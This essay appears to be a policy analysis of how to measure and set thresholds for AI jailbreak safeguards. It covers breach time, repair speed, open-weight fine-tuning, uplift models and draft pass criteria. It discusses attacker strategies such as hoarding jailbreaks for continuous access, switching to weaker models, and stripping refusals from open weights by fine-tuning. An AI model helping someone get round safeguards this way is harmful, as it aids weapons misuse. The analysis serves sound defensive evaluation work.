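On average, the attacker needs about four openings when repair is slower and about 1,100 when it is faster. Including the waits between openings and the openings that end too soon, this takes roughly nine months with slower repair and 186 years with faster repair. Fast repair is therefore far more valuable against a project that needs continuous access than against one that can stop and resume.

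The 186-year figure depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution of open periods. Suppose instead that the developer closes 19 jailbreaks in 20 after exactly one day but takes 21 days to notice and close the twentieth. The average is still 2 days, but 5% of openings last long enough for the attacker, whose average wait falls to about three and a half years. This case is probably more realistic, because the jailbreaks that stay open longest are the ones that monitoring misses. Developers should therefore report the longest open periods as well as the average.

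### What the calculation assumes about attackers

An attacker can save jailbreaks for later instead of using each one when it is found. Seven saved jailbreaks, each good for 2 days once in use, give about 14 unbroken days of access when used one after another. Finding seven at a rate of one every 60 days takes 420 days, so the whole project takes about 434 days instead of 186 years. Saving jailbreaks turns scattered days of access into a continuous run without increasing total access, and this removes most of the advantage that fast repair had against projects that need uninterrupted access.

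The hoard loses value if one repair closes several jailbreaks at once. Seven versions of one idea may provide only 2 days of access between them, so the overlap that complicates FAR.AI's price estimates matters a great deal here. Saved jailbreaks can also stop working when the developer changes the model for other reasons. If they last 180 days in storage on average, and the attacker finds one every 60 days, the hoard will settle at about three. Those three provide 6 days of continuous access if each lasts 2 days once used, which is too short for this project, but 30 days if each lasts 10, which is more than enough. Regular changes to the safeguards could therefore be useful even when the developer knows of no jailbreak to repair, provided each change passes the replay test.

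Several jailbreaks may also be open at the same time. If an attacker can use any of three equally protected models, and their openings are independent, at least one is open

1 − (60/70)³ = 37% of the time.

The 30-day project then takes about 81 days instead of 210, or about 320 instead of 930 with 2-day openings. In practice the models are not equally protected, and Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker stopped by one model can look for another that will help. If a weaker model is always open, the attacker can use its abilities without interruption, and the better safeguard withholds only the abilities that its own model has and the weaker one lacks. In July 2026, attackers could use Grok 4.5 in this way in four of the five domains they tested, but not in biology.

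The most important assumption is that the attacker needs the model on 30 separate days, because the attacker keeps every answer already received. An attacker who knows all the questions in advance and can ask them during one opening finishes the project in 62 days with fast repair and 70 with slow repair, mostly spent waiting for the first jailbreak. Peng and colleagues therefore say that rapid response suits misuse that requires a long series of exchanges, and that it may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

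Laboratory work may require a series of answers over time, because nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. In AISI's internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model during a difficult experiment were more likely to succeed. This is consistent with a need for continuing advice, although more persistent novices may have both asked more questions and succeeded more often. In a project that needs continuing advice, an attacker would lose a good deal when access ended, even if they had saved every earlier answer.

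The calculation also counts each day a breach stays open as a full day of help. This is nearly true for the strongest models, because they lost little accuracy under the best jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested.

### When the attacker has the model

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot repair those copies. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, and that users can switch off any separate monitoring. In the calculation above, the open period never ends, so the share of time with access approaches 100% after the attacker's first success.

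Fine-tuning, or training a model further on new examples, can remove its refusals. AISI measures the strength of open-weight safeguards by how long an expert needs for a strong universal attack. In its December 2025 comparison, AISI describes these times as very short compared with those for well-defended hosted models, and similar to those for weakly protected ones. The comparison doesn't measure the share of refusals that a given amount of fine-tuning removes, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would have to spend on training.

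Fine-tuning on one subject may also damage a model's safeguards on others. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes studies in which models trained to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A test of an open-weight safeguard should therefore check every dangerous domain after fine-tuning, including those the training examples did not cover. It should report how many examples the tester used, what the training cost, how often the model refused before and after, and how much ability it kept. If $100 of training reduces refusals from 95% to 5% without making the model less capable, the refusals add only $100 to an attacker's costs, and the attacker has to pay it only once.

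In FAR.AI's work, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable model, to draft candidate requests for their test and to answer each of the final 360 requests ten times. It worked dependably throughout the project, and an attacker with a private copy could rely on it in the same way.

The first successful circumvention of an open-weight model is permanent, so "sustainably circumvent" can't refer to how long access lasts. It could still refer to whether the model has the dangerous ability at all after someone removes its refusals. Developers can try to keep the model from learning that ability by leaving harmful material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this seems to work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It is hard to be sure that no harmful material slipped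 through, and AISI says it is still unclear how precisely the method can remove harmful abilities without also removing useful ones. An attacker could also fine-tune the model to teach it the missing material, so the appropriate measure would be how much effort that takes.

Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on hosted models can matter. In late 2025 AISI, using outside data, put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and Bengio and colleagues put the gap at under a year. In the illustration, 2-day repairs make a 30-day project take 930 days. But an attacker who waits eight months for a comparable open-weight model and then works without interruption for 30 days finishes in about 270 days. Better repairs add little delay beyond that point unless the developers of open-weight models keep the dangerous ability out. AISI calls the gap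 between closed and open-weight models an "adaptation buffer", time in which governments and others can prepare before the ability becomes cheap and widely available. For a given ability, a hosted model's safeguards need to hold for at least that long.

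## How much difficulty is enough

A safeguard is difficult enough to circumvent if the harm that attackers can still do with the model stays below an agreed limit. Knowing that a breach takes seven hours isn't enough to judge this, because the harm also depends on how long the attacker's project takes, how often the attacker has to find a new jailbreak, and how many attackers would give up because of the delay.

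Clymer and colleagues combine these in their example safety case, in which an imaginary developer has to argue that its model, with safeguards, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm, measured in deaths or dollars a year. The attackers are novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Only attempts that last more than two weeks count.

### From red-team hours to a curve

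Each red teamer works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find and then keeps working, the curve is flat for seven hours and then rises steeply. If the developer blocks each jailbreak after ten answers, the curve looks like a staircase, with seven flat hours before every step. Measuring only the time to the first breach would give seven hours in both cases.

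The developer measures two safeguards separately because they would distort the test. One is account bans, which would keep interrupting the red team's search. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open and tells red teamers when they would have been banned. For each such ban, it adds the time another team needed to get a new account. If a red teamer would have been banned twice and a new account takes five hours, the developer adds ten hours to the curve.

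The timing of repairs needs a different adjustment. The imaginary developer repairs its safeguards every 24 hours, but a red teamer with a working jailbreak could fulfil the whole set of requests in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues argue that a novice could use only a few answers a day, because other work takes up the rest of the day. During the test, the developer therefore also repairs its safeguards each time a red teamer has fulfilled three requests, the daily number in their safety case. This is fair only if attackers can't collect answers early and save them.

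### From the curve to expected harm

Specialists in the relevant weapons or attacks then estimate how much the delay reduces harm. The calculation uses these quantities:

- **a** is the number of attempts a year, and **D** is the damage that a successful attempt does.
- **f(t)** is the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to invest.
- **p₀(t)** is the chance of success after time t without the model, **p₁(t)** with an unguarded model, and **p₂(t)** with the safeguarded model.
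- **Q** is the number of requests that an attacker makes per day with an unguarded model.
- **E(r)** is the total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests fulfilled, which comes from the red team's curves.

The uplift U is the difference between the yearly harm with the safeguarded model, R₂, and the harm without any model, R₀:

(1) U = R₂ − R₀

(2) R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

(3) R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt

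(4) p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q).

Equation 4 shifts the attacker's success curve. An attacker who has received r answers is as likely to succeed as one who received r answers from an unguarded model, but takes E(r) longer to get them.

Equation 2, as published, uses the curve for the unguarded model where it should use p₀. This appears to be a misprint, since Clymer and colleagues define p₀ just above the equation and then never use it. As printed, the equation compares the safeguarded model with an unguarded one, so almost any safeguard would seem to reduce risk below the level without AI.

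Here is an invented project that needs 300 answers, of which the attacker can use 10 a day. With an unguarded model, it takes 30 working days. If the attacker spends seven hours finding one jailbreak that lasts, the project takes about 3% longer. If the developer closes every breach after 10 answers, the attacker needs 30 breaches, which take

30 × 7 = 210 hours, or about 26 working days.

The project then takes 56 days instead of 30.

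To estimate how the delay affects expected harm, suppose ten people a year attempt the project. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and a success does $1 billion of damage. Without the model, the work takes 120 days. Everyone keeps working for at least 10 days, and after that the share of people still working on day t is e^(−(t − 10)/40).

| Situation | Days to finish | Attackers who last that long | Expected harm a year | Uplift |
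|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 120 | 6% | $64 million | None |
| Unguarded model | 30 | 61% | $607 million | $543 million |
| One breach, never closed | 31 | 59% | $593 million | $529 million |
| Breaches closed after 100 answers | 33 | 57% | $568 million | $504 million |
| Breaches closed after 10 answers | 56 | 31% | $315 million | $251 million |

The time to breach is seven hours in each of the last three rows. The safeguards remove less than 3% of the uplift if the breach lasts, but more than half if the developer closes each breach after 10 answers.

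The developer can also work backwards from an accepted level of harm. To keep the uplift below $100 million a year, the developer has to make the project take about 82 days, which means attackers must spend about 420 hours evading safeguards. That is 14 hours per breach if each breach yields 10 answers, but 420 hours if a single breach lasts for the whole project. Whether a given time to breach is enough therefore depends on how quickly the developer closes breaches.

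The 14-hour figure also depends on the developer noticing every breach. If one in ten goes unnoticed and stays open, the attacker needs about ten breaches on average instead of 30, and some attackers will need only one. In this example, each breach would then have to take about 77 hours, more than five times as long, to keep the uplift below $100 million.

Differences between attackers matter for a similar reason. If half of them need one hour per breach and half need 13, the average is still seven, but the uplift in the last row rises from $251 million to $302 million because the fast attackers add more risk than the slow ones remove. A developer that reported only an average would understate the risk, so Clymer and colleagues keep the spread of the red team's results when they combine the curves.

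The model also assumes that attackers keep using the AI no matter how much the safeguards slow them down. In the example, the AI saves at most 90 working days, or 720 hours. An attacker who needed longer than that to evade the safeguards would finish sooner without the AI. The equations would then give a negative uplift, which an assessor should treat as zero.

### Why a month might be fast enough

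A safeguard that passes evaluation before release can fail later, for example when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer therefore follows three rules. It doesn't release a model if its estimated risk exceeds the threshold. It keeps paying red teamers after release, and lets them search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets as a novice might. When an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

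Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is short enough by simulating novices who start their attempts on random dates. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Each novice keeps their progress and continues at the speed an unguarded model allows. With the example settings, the yearly risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The risk rises gradually because the projects take months, and most attackers still have a lot of work left when the jailbreak appears.

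The three months have to cover detection as well as repair. If the repair takes one month, the developer has about two months to notice the problem. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its classifiers were not running on its human feedback platforms, so two months may not be enough for every kind of failure.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and intend it as a placeholder for the time a developer cautiously expects to need. The three-month delay depends just as much on the simulation's settings. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, but a well-publicised one could attract people who would otherwise not have tried, which would shorten the delay. However, the published outline of the program seems to count the progress made before the jailbreak twice. If the program does this, the simulated risk rises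 too quickly, and the true delay would be longer than three months.

### Where the calculation is weakest

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody has good data on how many people a year would try to build a weapon or how much damage a success would do. With 100 attempts in the example instead of ten, every dollar figure would be ten times as large.

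The proportions are more reliable, because the number of attempts and the damage cancel out. Closing breaches after 10 answers removes 54% of the uplift whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. If attackers were twice as persistent (80 instead of 40 in the formula for giving up), closing breaches at the same point would remove 41%. An assessor can therefore be more confident using the calculation to compare two safeguards than to show that either is safe.

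The most serious limit applies to harms that need only a few requests. An attacker who needs five answers can get them all from one breach, so the safeguards delay the project by seven hours even if the developer closes the breach that evening. Clymer and colleagues mostly consider slower projects, which involve many exchanges over days or weeks, and leave fast ones as an open problem.

A set of requests is also hard to compile when there are many routes to the same harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless work, because an attacker who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the others. More generally, they suggest choosing cautious values when uncertain, but warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden developers needlessly. Multiplying six or seven cautious assumptions together can make almost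 any model look unacceptable.

### Five steps for an evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process that doesn't depend on a particular risk model:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns its policies into requirements for the safeguards, and names the attackers and assumptions.
2. **Describe the safeguards.** The plan covers safeguards that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers out of the system, and those that maintain the other two over time.
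3. **Collect evidence.** This can include red-team results, tests on fixed sets of requests and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of it or assess it.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was strong enough at release.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification, shares it with relevant outsiders for criticism, and may publish a redacted version.

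Anthropic's policy only partly completes the first step, since it names the attackers but sets no requirement that a test could show to be unmet. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces Clymer and colleagues' paper, argues that thresholds on measured effectiveness would allow transparent decisions about releasing a model, but the institute doesn't supply those thresholds either.

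### Draft criteria for two kinds of attacker

The table below illustrates possible thresholds. One column covers the individuals and small teams in Anthropic's row for non-novel weapons, and the other covers a funded programme of the kind in Anthropic's row for novel weapons. The 80 hours comes from the invented example, and $30,000 is the most that Clymer and colleagues' novice could spend. The other thresholds are guesses that a real standard would have to replace.

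| Measure | Small team | Funded programme | Test method | Evidence for 95% confidence | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | No known, open jailbreak works on half of requests | The same, including long agentic tasks | 103 unseen requests, five tries each, with people reading near misses | At most 42 successes | 90 days or any update |
| Time to breach | At least 80 hours on average | At least 500 hours on average | Experts with automated tools | 240 or 1,500 hours without a breach | 90 days, any update or a much better attack tool |
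| Cost to attack | Over $30,000 for the whole project | Report the figure, with no pass mark | Price the labour, requests and accounts used in the time test, and look for jailbreaks on sale | Lower bound from the time test | 90 days or a change in prices |
| Response latency | 90% of breaches closed to everyone within a day | 95% within a day | Jailbreaks planted in ordinary traffic | All of 29, or all of 59, closed in time | 180 days or a change in monitoring |
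| Repeat tests | Under 1% of variants work, and a new jailbreak takes 80 hours | Under 1% of variants work, and a new jailbreak takes 500 hours | Replay, 1,000 variants and a fresh search by the original finder | At most 4 working variants, then 240 or 1,500 hours without a breach | Each repair or update |

A safeguard should also fail the success-rate test if a jailbreak works reliably on a step where novices usually get stuck, no matter how low the jailbreak's average success rate is. Every row also needs a limit on the share of ordinary traffic the safeguards may refuse, perhaps 0.1%.

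Some of these tests are practical now. A small-team time test needs 240 hours without a breach, which is six weeks of full-time work for one expert, or about 380 hours with one breach. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours on Fable 5.1 would be too few. The latency test is harder to arrange because it needs 29 jailbreaks that still work, and a developer with good safeguards may not have that many. The developer could instead switch off the relevant classifier for the test accounts, as long as the monitoring under test stays on. The confidence level for variants is approximate because 1,000 versions of one jailbreak may succeed or fail together.

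A safeguard that met every criterion in the programme column would still only delay such a programme. Five specialists working full time put in 500 hours in two and a half weeks. If the developer misses one breach in 20, the specialists can expect to need about 50 weeks to find one that stays open. A year's delay may give governments enough time to prepare, but most people would not take "unlikely to reliably jailbreak" to mean that. Showing by red teaming that a safeguard would hold for much longer than a year would take tens of thousands of hours, so a developer also needs other barriers against this attacker, such as identity checks or leaving the dangerous ability out of the model.

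### The case against fixed numbers

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which protections will then be needed. It prefers to require a strong argument and let developers choose their methods. It hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time. The worked example gives some support to this approach. The required time to breach was 14, 77 or 420 hours, depending on how well the developer detected and closed breaches, so a policy that set the same required time for every developer would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

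Developers could also try to pass the test without reducing the risk. A developer that knows the test requests can train its classifiers on them. One that chooses the red team can hire people who are competent but not exceptional, or give them shares in the company, so that they lose money if they delay a release. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer hide the test requests from the people who build the safeguards, use red teamers who have no stake in the company, pay them a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and replace those who do much worse than the rest. These measures help, but a developer that runs its own test can still choose when to stop, so outsiders should run at least the final test.

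Fixed numbers also go out of date. Anthropic's 2023 figure of many dozens of expert hours per topic didn't include a number of requests, and today a tester with automated tools can send 100 an hour. A company could meet the old figure with testers who type every request by hand, even if a program could break the same safeguard overnight. An outdated number can be harmful, because a developer that passes the test can present the result as proof of safety and has less reason to do more.

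### The case for fixed numbers

Without a number, the developer decides whether its own argument is strong. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of version 3.0, Mowshowitz objects that even readers who trust Anthropic to do this may not trust its competitors. He concludes that until there is a process people can trust, the requirement needs to be more concrete or it "won't have teeth". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria, observes that new laws increasingly use these policies to hold companies to account. This makes the lack of a number matter more, because a regulator can hardly enforce "strong argument" without inventing its own standard.

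A vague standard can also hurt developers. In June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern. Fortune (2026) reported that when the controls ended, the company promised to let federal authorities test new models before release. Those officials will have to decide what result is good enough, and Anthropic could more easily contest a decision if both sides had agreed on a pass mark beforehand.

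Numbers also make results comparable between companies and over time. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents a shared jailbreak benchmark as a way for organisations to set targets, make changes and check them with follow-up tests. If the time to breach falls from 300 hours to 200 and then 120 over three releases, a developer with a minimum of 80 hours has early warning that a later release could fall below it. It may need that warning, because Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A developer that has promised only a strong argument, with no minimum, can explain away each decline separately.

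Timm and colleagues distinguish a sufficient level of difficulty from a minimum. They agree that a sufficient level is complicated to define, because attackers vary and look for the weakest point, and because a full safety case needs detailed risk modelling. Their Minimal Standard avoids this problem by requiring only known defences against common attacks. They also argue that flaws an automated search can find with few resources take few resources to fix, so failing the minimum is hard to excuse.

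This answers much of Anthropic's objection. A pass mark that expires after 90 days doesn't require anyone to predict what protection a future model will need, which, as the company rightly says, nobody can do today. Developers also already run most of the necessary tests. Numbers are probably best used as limits that trigger action. A developer that misses one would have to restrict access or explain publicly, with outside review, why the risk is still acceptable. A developer that passes would still need a safety case for the attacks that the tests leave out.

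### A demand for no jailbreaks

The simplest standard a government could set is that a model may stay on the market only if nobody can jailbreak it. That is stricter than the goal David Sacks gave for the export controls on Fable 5. According to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the controls were meant to make Anthropic fix one reported jailbreak. A developer can fix one jailbreak, and a replay test can confirm the fix.

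Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also reports Anthropic's claim that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, which supports the claim. Timm and colleagues describe even the safeguards that withstood all their attacks as imperfect.

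Nobody could verify that a developer had met the demand, either. If a million varied attacks all fail, an assessor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in a million succeed. Attackers who sent a billion similar requests might still get up to 3,000 harmful answers. A developer could guarantee that a model has no jailbreaks only by stopping it from answering at all, and developers who moved toward that would block even more legitimate work than Fable 5's cyber classifiers already do.

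A rule that allowed no jailbreaks would also discourage testing. If any jailbreak could take a product off the market, developers would have good reason not to look for them, and outside researchers would have to weigh each report against the chance of shutting down a service many people use. Since every model would break the rule, officials would in practice choose which companies to punish.

A limit of zero does work for overdue fixes, since a government could require developers to fix every known jailbreak above an agreed severity by an agreed deadline. An assessor can check this against a log of reports and repairs. Developers would also have less to fear from looking for jailbreaks, because finding one would only start the time allowed for fixing it. If this rule had existed in June, the dispute over Amazon's report would have been about how severe the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic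 had fixed it in time.
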